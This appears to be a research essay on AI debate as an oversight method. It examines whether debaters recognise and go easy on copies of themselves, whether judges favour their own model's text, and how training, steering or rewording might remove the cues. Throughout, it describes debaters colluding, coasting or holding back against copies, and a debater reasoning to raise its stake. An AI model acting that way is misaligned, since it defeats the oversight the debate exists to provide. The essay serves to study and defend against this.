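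The models placed their opening bets before reading any of the opponent's case, so the drop from 72.9% to 64.1% almost certainly came from the prompt. But the prompt described the opponent as both a copy and equally good. Models told to expect "a highly skilled debater" opened at nearly the same level, 63.9%, so the models may have been responding to the opponent's strength rather than its identity. A prompt describing a different model of equal skill would help separate the two effects.

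DeepSeek's chat model opened 20 points lower against a copy than against other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened 11 points lower, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B hardly changed.

When the prompt gave the chance of winning as 50%, some models probably repeated the number. All 12 of o3-mini's opening bets were exactly 50. The average of 50.0% is partly a coincidence, because Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, while others opened above 50%. Those two models also account for about half of the later rise to 57%. They ended at 54% and 62%, so much of their rise brought them closer to the correct figure of 50%. Still, every model's average closing bet was at least 50%, and most were higher.

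It's also unclear how much effect that sentence has. In another version, both debaters could see each other's bets, and the prompt in the paper's appendix again gives the chance as exactly 50%, but the opening bets averaged 63.5%. According to the main text, this version only implied the 50% chance, so either the appendix is wrong or the sentence sometimes had little effect.

### What a bet measures

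Prasad and Nguyen treat a bet as the model's estimate of its chance of winning, but the betting rules don't reward an honest estimate. According to those rules, the winner receives its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser loses its bet. Call the model's bet x, its opponent's bet y and its chance of winning p. If the winner gets its own stake back and gains only y, its expected gain is

p × y − (1 − p) × x

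This falls as x rises, so a model that wanted only to collect tokens would bet nothing, however confident it was. If the winner gains x as well as y, the expected gain is

p × y + (2p − 1) × x

In this case, the model should bet everything when p is above 0.5 and nothing when p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all bets are equally good. A model with a 64% chance does not do best by betting 64 under either reading.

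Most models seem to have bet roughly what they believed anyway. In debates between copies, the bets matched the private reasoning in 86% of cases, according to a separate model that compared them. But the bets were higher than the confidence expressed in the reasoning in 11.6% of cases, compared with 3.1% when the opponent was a different model.

A private note by a model arguing against a motion suggests a reason. The model wrote that its opponent had the same logic and would "certainly bet a high amount too", so it should bet the maximum. This resembles the reasoning of models that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma because they expected a similar player to make the same choice. Here it led the model to raise the stakes. The conclusion was mistaken because x and y appear in separate terms in both formulas, so a higher bet by the copy doesn't make a higher bet by the model more worthwhile.

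### Whether the arguments changed

The study shows that information about an opponent can change a model's stated confidence. It doesn't show whether that information changes how the model argues, because Prasad and Nguyen didn't measure collusion or restraint and report no comparison of the speeches across prompts. Their panel of AI judges scored only the debates between different models, and agreed unanimously on just 38% of those.

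The format also made it hard for a debater to go easy on its opponent openly. Each rebuttal had to quote the opponent's exact claims and attack them, and debaters were told that unanswered arguments would count as conceded. A debater could still hold back by choosing a weak objection over a strong one, but this wouldn't show in its bet.

Prasad and Nguyen released their transcripts, which could provide a first answer. In two versions of the experiment, the same models debated copies of themselves on the same motions. One prompt identified the opponent as a copy, while the other mentioned a highly skilled debater. If debaters missed more of the serious flaws in their opponent's case when they knew they were facing a copy, that would be evidence that they were holding back.

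The bets are weak evidence against mutual restraint, because a debater that puts its chance of beating an identical opponent at 75% doesn't seem to expect the two to perform alike. But a model could overrate its own speeches and still predict its copy's tactics correctly.

### Labels in cooperative debates

Some researchers use "debate" for a different procedure, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The agents have no assigned sides and no judge. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied groups of five copies of one model, with each agent reading one other agent's answer. The standard prompt labeled one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's, without identifying that other agent as a copy.

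The researchers looked only at cases in which the agent and its peer gave different answers. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. The two shares may not add up to 1, because the agent can also choose a third answer. On 272 medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B had a conformity of 0.800 and an obstinacy of 0.192, a gap of 0.608 in favor of the peer.

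An agent might switch because it finds the peer's answer more plausible or because the answer came from a peer. To separate these reasons, Choi and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a count for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's count divided by the total. Reading an answer adds to its count, by w_self if the answer is the agent's own and by w_peer if it is the peer's. If α_self and α_peer are the counts beforehand, then

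conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / new total

Suppose an agent starts with a count of 4 for its own answer and 3 for its peer's, with no other options. Reading both answers adds 1 to its own count and 4 to the peer's. The counts are now 5 and 7, so the agent has a 7/12 (58%) chance of switching, even though it found its own answer more plausible at first.

The identity bias coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive value means that the labels make the agent defer to its peer, and a negative one means that they make it favor itself. Because copies start out with the same beliefs, neither the agent's answer nor its peer's should be more plausible on average. Without labels, the agent should therefore weight them equally, and the gap should disappear. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024 without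 labels, for a coefficient of 0.584.

Deference was much more common than self-bias. The coefficient was positive, indicating deference, in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B, which favored its own answers on grade-school math and, very slightly, on the medical questions. The effect of the labels grew in a second round of debate, when agents were already responding to revised answers.

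But the coefficient probably measures more than the effect of the labels. The standard prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's second, followed by an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions". When the researchers removed the labels, they also put the answers in random order, so some of the apparent deference could come from the order or from an instruction that seemed to refer only to the peer. Keeping the labels but shuffling the order would show how much.

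Deference can spread mistakes. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the new prompt reduced switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one by 64%, and switches from wrong to right by only 15%. Overall accuracy still changed little in the three models compared, which the researchers say their theory predicts. Suppose an agent has a count of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, and the answers it reads add 2 in total. Copies with the same beliefs are right 70% of the time, so on average 1.4 of the 2 goes to the right answer. The agent's chance of being right is then 8.4/12, or still 70%. Changing the weights affects whose answer the agent follows, but not how often those answers are right.

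### Why removing labels doesn't hide a copy

Removing the labels worked in these experiments because the same model had written both answers, so the agent could not easily tell from style which was its own. If two different models took part, each might still recognize its own answer by its wording, which removing the labels does not change.

Choi and colleagues tested a milder difference by giving copies different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. With labels removed, the remaining gap was somewhat larger with these roles than without them, rising from 0.024 to 0.055 for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.027 to 0.083 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.036 to 0.071 for GPT-OSS 20B. Agents may have picked up clues to which answer was theirs, but the increases are small and could have other causes.

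A model in a competitive debate has a side to defend, so it has to be able to identify its own speeches. Developers can hide only which model wrote the other speeches. Even then, the shared style that made two answers hard to tell apart in a cooperative group would be a clue that the opponent is a copy.

It's also uncertain whether the deference would carry over to debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) instructed debaters to make winning their primary objective and forbade them to concede or abandon their assigned statement. A model that tends to defer to peers could follow these rules and still criticize its opponent less sharply, but neither study measured this.

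### Copies that share a belief

When a model has a firm opinion on a question and debates itself, one copy has to argue against what both believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied how belief affects a debater. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, 300 contested questions five times each, most of them moral dilemmas. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. The models debated one another with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and in one of the two formats each model argued both sides of every question.

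All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual speeches by the same model, it usually chose the one that argued against the model's beliefs. It rated these speeches as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

The researchers suggest that arguing against one's own belief, like lying, takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. Those arguments may still have lost because of the opinions of the judge, Haiku. In the debates where each model argued both sides, Haiku chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' moral views, it would often already favor the side a debater believed in.

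In another part of the study, models chose which side to argue after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their beliefs. They often switched to the side the judge would like, which they rarely did without the description. Information about another participant, in this case the judge rather than the opponent, can therefore affect what a model argues as well as how confident it is.

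All these debates were between different models, so the results may not apply to copies. If they do, two copies may write less alike in a debate than elsewhere, because the one arguing against its belief attacks more and cites more evidence. That would make it harder for either to recognize the other by style.

Such differences could also help the judge for the wrong reason. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Their debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. A concession reveals the answer even if neither side has made a good argument. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing more plausible wrong answers and rewriting the prompts. A judge could similarly learn to use subtler signs, such as a more aggressive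 tone.

In an experiment, these signs would raise the judge's accuracy and make debate look more reliable than it is. The signs might disappear once training rewarded models for winning from either side. Khan and colleagues caution that training had inclined their debaters to be honest, and that debate may work less well with deceptive models.

### A judge that shares a model with the debaters

If the judge tends to favor text by its own model, the effect on the verdict depends on how many of the debaters share that model. Suppose the judge chooses the first debater with probability

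σ(δ + c + b × (s₁ − s₂))

where σ turns any number into a probability, as in the earlier formula for self-preference. Here δ is how much better the first debater's case is, c is how strongly the judge already leans toward that debater's answer, and b is the judge's preference for its own model's text. For each debater, s is 1 if it shares the judge's model and 0 if it doesn't.

When both debaters share the judge's model, s₁ − s₂ is zero and the self-preference cancels out. It also cancels if neither does. If only one does, b remains. Take an honest debater with a slightly better case (δ = 0.4), a judge with no prior opinion (c = 0) and a b of 0.5:

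| Who shares the judge's model | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| Both debaters or neither | 60% |
| Only the honest debater | 71% |
| Only the dishonest debater | 48% |

Researchers who swap the sides and average the results could miss this self-preference. Averaging the judge's accuracies of 71% and 48% gives about 59%, almost the same as with no self-preference. But the model that shares the judge's weights wins 71% of its debates when honest and 52% when dishonest, or 62% overall against an equally good rival. Training on these verdicts would reward it for resembling the judge.

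Using copies of the same model for both debaters removes this problem but not c, the judge's lean toward one answer. If the judge leans toward the wrong answer with a c of −0.8, the honest debater wins only 40% of the time. A judge that is also a copy will often share the debaters' mistakes, so the debater with the right answer may have to defend something that neither it nor the judge believes.

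Khan and colleagues likewise conclude that self-preference isn't an issue when both debaters are the same model. In debates between different models, changing the judge altered the ranking of their 20 debaters, but they saw "no clear sign" that judges ranked their own model higher, though a comparison of rankings could easily miss a small bias. GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive debater when it was also the judge. But people judging the models one at a time also found it more persuasive than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, so self-preference can't fully explain its lead.

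Some of their debates used GPT-4-Turbo in every role. It wrote 16 drafts of each speech for both sides, chose the drafts most likely to persuade, and judged the debate. When speeches were selected this way, the best AI judge was right about 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two possible answers. Accuracy also improved more when the same model selected the drafts and judged the debate than when the base version of GPT-4 selected them. At least in this setting, tailoring speeches to the judge helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

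That result may not apply where the judge has strong opinions. The judges hadn't read the stories, so they had little basis for favoring either answer, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. On a scientific question, the judge might already share the debaters' mistaken belief and have no passage to check it against.

### Recognizing a copy without being told

A brief search of research papers from June 2025 onward turned up no experiment in which a debater worked out for itself that its opponent was a copy and then changed its strategy, but the search was too limited to rule one out. Prasad and Nguyen told their debaters that the opponent was a copy, and the agents in Choi and colleagues' study weren't competing.

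Researchers could look for signs of recognition in debates they have already run. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a private space for reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge could see, and many of their debates were between copies. If a debater remarked there that its opponent's writing looked familiar, researchers would know it had considered whether it recognized the opponent. They could conclude much less from the absence of such remarks, since models can react to text without mentioning that they recognize it.

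A better experiment would put the same serious flaw in the opponent's opening speech and count how often the debater points it out. The opponent would sometimes be a copy of the debater and sometimes an equally skilled model from another family, and the prompt would not identify which. To keep the flaw equally easy to find, both opponents would have to make the same argument in their own words. If debaters pointed out the flaw less often when facing a copy, they would be responding to something in its writing. Repeating the test with true and false descriptions of the opponent's identity would show whether the writing or the description mattered more.

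## Training, steering and other ways to remove the ability

If debaters do go easier on copies of themselves, developers could retrain the model, adjust its activations or change the debate. Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers about authorship down to chance, but no published experiment appears to show that it makes a model unable to recognize its own text. A remedy can have any of four aims:

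| Aim | Sign of success | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from saying that it recognizes its text | Its answers about authorship are no better than chance | Its activations still differ for its own text, and it may act on the difference |
| Remove the internal signal | Its activations don't distinguish its own text from other text | It may know from the setup that it faces a copy |
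| Stop it from acting on the signal | It argues the same way against copies and other models | It can still recognize a copy, and might use this in a new situation |
| Hide the cues | The speeches don't reveal who wrote them | It can recognize its text wherever the cues reappear |

Getting a model to deny that it wrote a text is probably the easiest of these methods and the least useful, because debaters aren't asked who wrote the other side's speeches. A useful method would make the debater treat a copy like any other opponent.

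### Training on random labels

Panickssery and colleagues tried a simple way to remove self-recognition in 2024. Besides training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, they trained both models to answer "1" or "2" at random. The models trained on random answers fit the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the others. But a model that answers every question at random will score 0.5 on both tests without being a fairer judge.

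Random labels also give a model no reason to stop noticing style. Suppose the label is "1" half the time, regardless of the text, and the model gives "1" a probability of p. Its average penalty in training is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.5. Once the model's answers contain no information about authorship, training has nothing left to correct, even if the model's activations still contain that information.

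Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, used random labels to disrupt self-recognition. Each of their 2,000 examples contained a news article, a summary by the model and a summary by Claude 2.1, with one summary labeled at random as the model's own. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

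Training on both random labels and harmful examples, in either order, made Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B more misaligned than training on harmful examples alone. GPT-4.1 has no scores because OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version trained on both. Tagade and colleagues conclude that disrupting self-recognition makes misalignment worse. If they are right, removing the ability could make a model less safe in other ways.

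The evidence for this side effect is weak because every model tested this way had also had harmful training. That training alone lowered recognition to about chance in all but one of the combinations of model and dataset. When training on random labels came second, there was usually little recognition left to remove, yet misalignment still rose. Training on 2,000 meaningless answers may increase misalignment whatever the question is. Random labels for an unrelated task, such as counting words, would have tested this.

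In another of their results, however, a weaker cue to the model's identity went with better behavior. Qwen's default instructions begin by identifying the model as Qwen. Leaving these instructions out during harmful training reduced misalignment on all three datasets, and more than halved it for risky financial advice.

Tagade and colleagues also trained models with correct labels before the harmful examples. Of the four preparatory trainings for GPT-4.1, only this one lowered all four measures of misalignment. Developers who removed self-recognition might therefore lose a defense, though its value is uncertain. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tried the same defense with 500 articles, and it underperformed. The paper notes that the original used about 10,000 articles, but Tagade and colleagues describe a set of 2,000 examples.

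### A clue that retraining leaves in place

A model usually picks each word according to the probabilities it assigns. This makes its own text recognizable in a way that retraining can't remove.

Suppose a model gives "because" a probability of 0.7 and "since" 0.3. The average surprise it expects is its entropy, 0.61 nats. If it writes many sentences using these probabilities, the average surprise when it reads them back will also be 0.61. If another model prefers "since" 70% of the time, the average surprise is

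0.7 × (−ln 0.3) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.7) = 0.95 nats

Retraining might change the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, but the model and its copies would then write with the new probabilities, so their text would again be exactly as surprising as the model expects. Training couldn't remove this match, though it could stop the model from using it.

In practice, predictability may be only a weak clue that a model wrote a text. A copy defending the other answer has a different prompt, which changes its probabilities, and a model may find text from other models trained on similar data almost as predictable as its own. But *From Simulation to Enaction* found that models react more strongly to their own text as they get larger, so developers may have more to suppress in the larger models they would want as debaters.

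### Steering a judge away from its own text

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used it to reduce harmful self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B. The model compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided by majority vote which summary was better.

The researchers made steering vectors in two ways. In the first, they took Llama's average activations when it gave an unbiased verdict and subtracted its average activations when it wrongly chose its own summary. In the second, they optimized a vector over 20 steps so that adding it made Llama more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary in cases where it had wrongly chosen its own. They made both kinds with and without labels showing Llama which summary it had written.

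For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on pairs of preferred and rejected verdicts, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). They also warned Llama about self-preference in the prompt, but this corrected none of the wrong votes.

The first three columns of figures show how often each method reversed Llama's original vote. The last column shows how many verdicts would then be correct in an invented set of 300 cases, 100 of each kind. Llama's original votes are correct in 200 of them.

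| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Right votes for itself | Right votes for GPT-3.5 | Correct out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 230 |
| Optimized vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% | 200 |
| Averaged vector, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% | 187 |
| Averaged vector, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% | 184 |
| Optimized vector, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% | 62 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the wrong votes, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of Llama's correct votes for itself. The averaged vectors mostly made Llama vote for GPT-3.5, whichever summary was better. In this invented set, no vector would make Llama more accurate overall, but DPO would, even though it corrected only half as many of the wrong votes. The researchers say they used all the examples of each kind for DPO training, so its results may be worse on new summaries.

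The panel's verdicts are also doubtful on the votes that matter most, those it counted as wrong votes by Llama for its own summary. Human reviewers agreed with the panel on 80.2% of 283 decisions overall, but on only 43.8% of these. Each decision was between two summaries, so the reviewers sided with Llama in most of these cases. By their judgment, reversing the votes would often have made Llama's choices worse.

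A steering vector for debaters would be harder to make because the same method would need labeled examples of debaters arguing fully and of debaters holding back against copies, which nobody has. Subtracting the authorship vector found in Llama 3 stops the model from claiming texts as its own, but that experiment didn't test how the model argues. Steering could also overcorrect, as it did with the judge, and make a debater attack a copy's sound arguments along with its mistakes.

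*Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that fine-tuning judges can reduce some of their biases, but that the training data may leave gaps and the improvement may not carry over to other subjects. For example, training a debater to treat copies fairly in debates about short stories might do little to make it fair in debates about computer code.

### Splitting up the verdict

Yang, Hu and colleagues, who measured self-preference in 20 models, tried to reduce it by changing only the prompt. The judge must choose between two answers on each of five qualities: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on at least three wins overall. The judge then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order, and the researchers calculate its bias as before.

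A familiar style could raise a judge's overall impression of an answer. Asking the judge which answer is more accurate might reduce the style's influence, but it doesn't stop the judge from recognizing its own answer.

The researchers tested the four models with the strongest self-preference, and it fell in all of them, by 31.5% on average. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, it fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, which is still slightly above the researchers' cutoff of 0.08 for substantial bias. For the other three models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two versions of Gemma 3), it fell by only about 10% or 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the four-model average.

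The judges remained about as good at picking the better answer when the difference in quality was large. But the researchers didn't report results for models biased against their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the method simply makes judges choose their own answers less often, it would make that bias worse.

The paper is also unclear about the baseline the method improved on. One part describes the original test as a choice between two answers, while another describes the judge scoring each answer separately. The original bias figures match those from the two-answer choice, so that is probably the right comparison.

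A majority vote doesn't reduce bias by itself. If a judge picks its own answer with probability 0.6 on each of five qualities, and the choices are independent, its answer wins the vote 68% of the time. The method helps only if the separate questions are less prone to bias than the overall one. Asking whether a program handles empty input might be less prone to bias than asking which program has more depth.

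Developers could require a debater to answer each of its opponent's claims separately. This would make it harder to ignore a claim, but the debater could still hold back by choosing weak objections.

### Reasoning before answering

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, more so in math and programming than on general knowledge questions. This difference makes sense if reasoning helps a judge find its own mistakes, since working through a calculation can reveal an error but may not supply a missing fact. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they tested reasoning against their baseline.

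Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first sometimes raised self-preference slightly. Because the baseline accounts for most of the harmful self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues measured, a remedy could lower the raw rate considerably just by making the judge more competent. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the judge had stopped favoring its own text.

Reasoning could help a debater find flaws in its opponent's case, but it could also help the debater work out who the opponent is and whether holding back would be to its own advantage. Developers can read the reasoning for signs that the debater is considering this, although models can react to their own text without mentioning it.

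### Rewording the speeches

Developers could have a third model reword every speech before the opponent reads it. If it rewords them well, speeches by copies and by other models will have the same style. Removing names or labels would leave the differences in style.

Rewording would leave the content in place, including examples and lines of reasoning that a copy would also have chosen. It could also damage an argument. If the third model changes "most patients recover" to "patients recover", the opponent can attack a claim the debater never made. Quotations would have to stay unchanged, and the judge and the opponent would need to see the same version.

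Rewording also can't hide what the debater knows about the protocol. In the earlier example of two debaters that can coast, an evidential reasoner gains by coasting only if the chance that its opponent will follow is above 0.9. Suppose rewording completely removes the evidence that the debater got from three speeches. With the other figures as before, the chance that the opponent will follow is:

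| Share of opponents that are copies | Original speeches | Reworded speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If every opponent is a copy and the debater knows this, rewording the speeches makes no difference. If 90% of opponents are copies, rewording brings the debater's estimate of the chance that it faces a copy just below the threshold. Adding other models as opponents has a larger effect, and works best combined with rewording. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but in any such example, hiding the style only returns the debater to what it believed before reading the speeches.

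### Using different models as debaters

Always pairing two different models means that no model debates a copy of itself, but the models may not be equally strong. Suppose the honest side has a slightly better case and would win 60% of the time against an equally strong opponent. If one model is a much better debater, the honest side might win 80% of the time when that model defends it and only 35% when the weaker one does.

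Holding every debate twice, with the models switching sides, can correct for this. If the same model wins both times, the result is better evidence of its skill than of the right answer. An answer that wins both times is right 68% of the time in this example, assuming the two verdicts are independent. The figure for two debates between equal models is almost the same (69%), because the stronger model's advantage helps each answer once. But the same answer wins both debates only 41% of the time, compared with 52% for equal models, so more questions remain undecided.

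Switching sides doesn't help with mistakes that both models make. If neither model has learned that a drug is dangerous for children, neither will raise it, whichever side it defends. Models from different companies can also write alike. For example, Claude and Gemini models attributed most of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. A debater might mistake a similar model for a copy of itself, or expect it to make the same choices because its reasoning seems familiar.

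Using different models also gives up the main advantage of self-play, an opponent that improves at the same rate. Whenever one model fell behind, developers would have to train it further or replace it to keep the debate fair.

### Training on wins

Rewarding only wins might be enough to make a debater argue as hard as it can against copies of itself, because holding back loses debates. But this training doesn't target the ability to recognize copies, and could even strengthen it if recognizing a copy helps a debater predict the next objection.

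Developers may not mind if debaters can still recognize their own outputs, as long as the reward keeps them in competition. But the ability may remain when the same model later does other work, such as reviewing code written by a copy, where nothing rewards it for finding the copy's mistakes. Even during training, rewards can't reinforce arguments that a debater never makes.

### Why success is hard to verify

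A model can get every question about authorship wrong and still be able to recognize its own text. On the test by Bai and colleagues, a model that had only learned to deny writing anything would score 90%, because 90% of the texts are not its own. Developers would therefore need to measure balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on its own texts and on texts by others, which should be close to 50% if the ability is gone. A much lower score would mean that the model can still tell the texts apart, because it consistently picks the wrong author.

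Fine-tuning can also make what a model says about its outputs inconsistent with the outputs themselves. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow sets of harmful data. Some of the resulting models often gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned and rejected their own harmful outputs.

Checking the activations is better, but a simple check could miss the signal. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's activations for its own texts and for other texts were almost identical by one common measure (0.94 to 0.98 out of 1). They could still separate the two groups by comparing the main directions in which the activations varied. The separation became clearer when they asked the model about authorship. Nobody asks a debater about authorship, so developers should examine activations from actual debates as well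 as from direct questions.

Removing the ability once may not be enough, because it might come back easily. Panickssery and colleagues substantially raised GPT-3.5's ability to recognize its own outputs by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. Two examples were enough to raise the correlation (Kendall's τ) between its recognition and preference scores on XSUM from 0.41 to 0.69. If fine-tuning to remove the ability has only broken the link between the activations and the answer, a few examples might restore that link, and ordinary training on debates could do the same by accident.

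### A test of removal

A convincing test would first measure how the model debates and how well it distinguishes its own text from text of the same length by equally strong models. Developers would then train the model to recognize its own writing less well, using several kinds of writing but no debate speeches, so that they could check whether the effect carries over to debate. Afterward, they would retest recognition on new texts written by the trained model, because its style may have changed and its future opponents will be copies of the new version.

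Next, researchers would train a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations to see whether they still reveal authorship. A probe can probably tell almost any two writing styles apart, so success alone wouldn't show that the model still recognizes its own writing. The researchers would need a comparison, such as how easily the same kind of probe separates texts by two other models. If it separates the model's own texts from others more easily than that, some of the self-recognition signal remains.

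The developers would then briefly retrain one copy of the model to recognize its own text, using perhaps ten correctly labeled examples, and train another copy to recognize a different model's text with the same number of examples. If the first copy learns much faster, it probably still had most of the ability.

Finally, they would measure behavior by planting the same flaw in opponents' speeches, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Here are some invented rates at which the debater points it out:

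| | Against other models | Against copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Successful removal | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Damaged debater | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

The gap alone isn't enough, because a debater that has become worse at finding flaws in everyone's speeches could also have no gap. Small gaps also take many debates to detect. With rates around 75%, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 1,200 debates against each kind of opponent.

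Developers should repeat these debates with the briefly retrained copy, and with prompts that reveal whether the opponent is a copy. If the gap returns after retraining on ten examples, the original training only suppressed the ability. If it returns when the prompt identifies the opponent, the debater still treats copies differently and has lost only one way of recognizing them.
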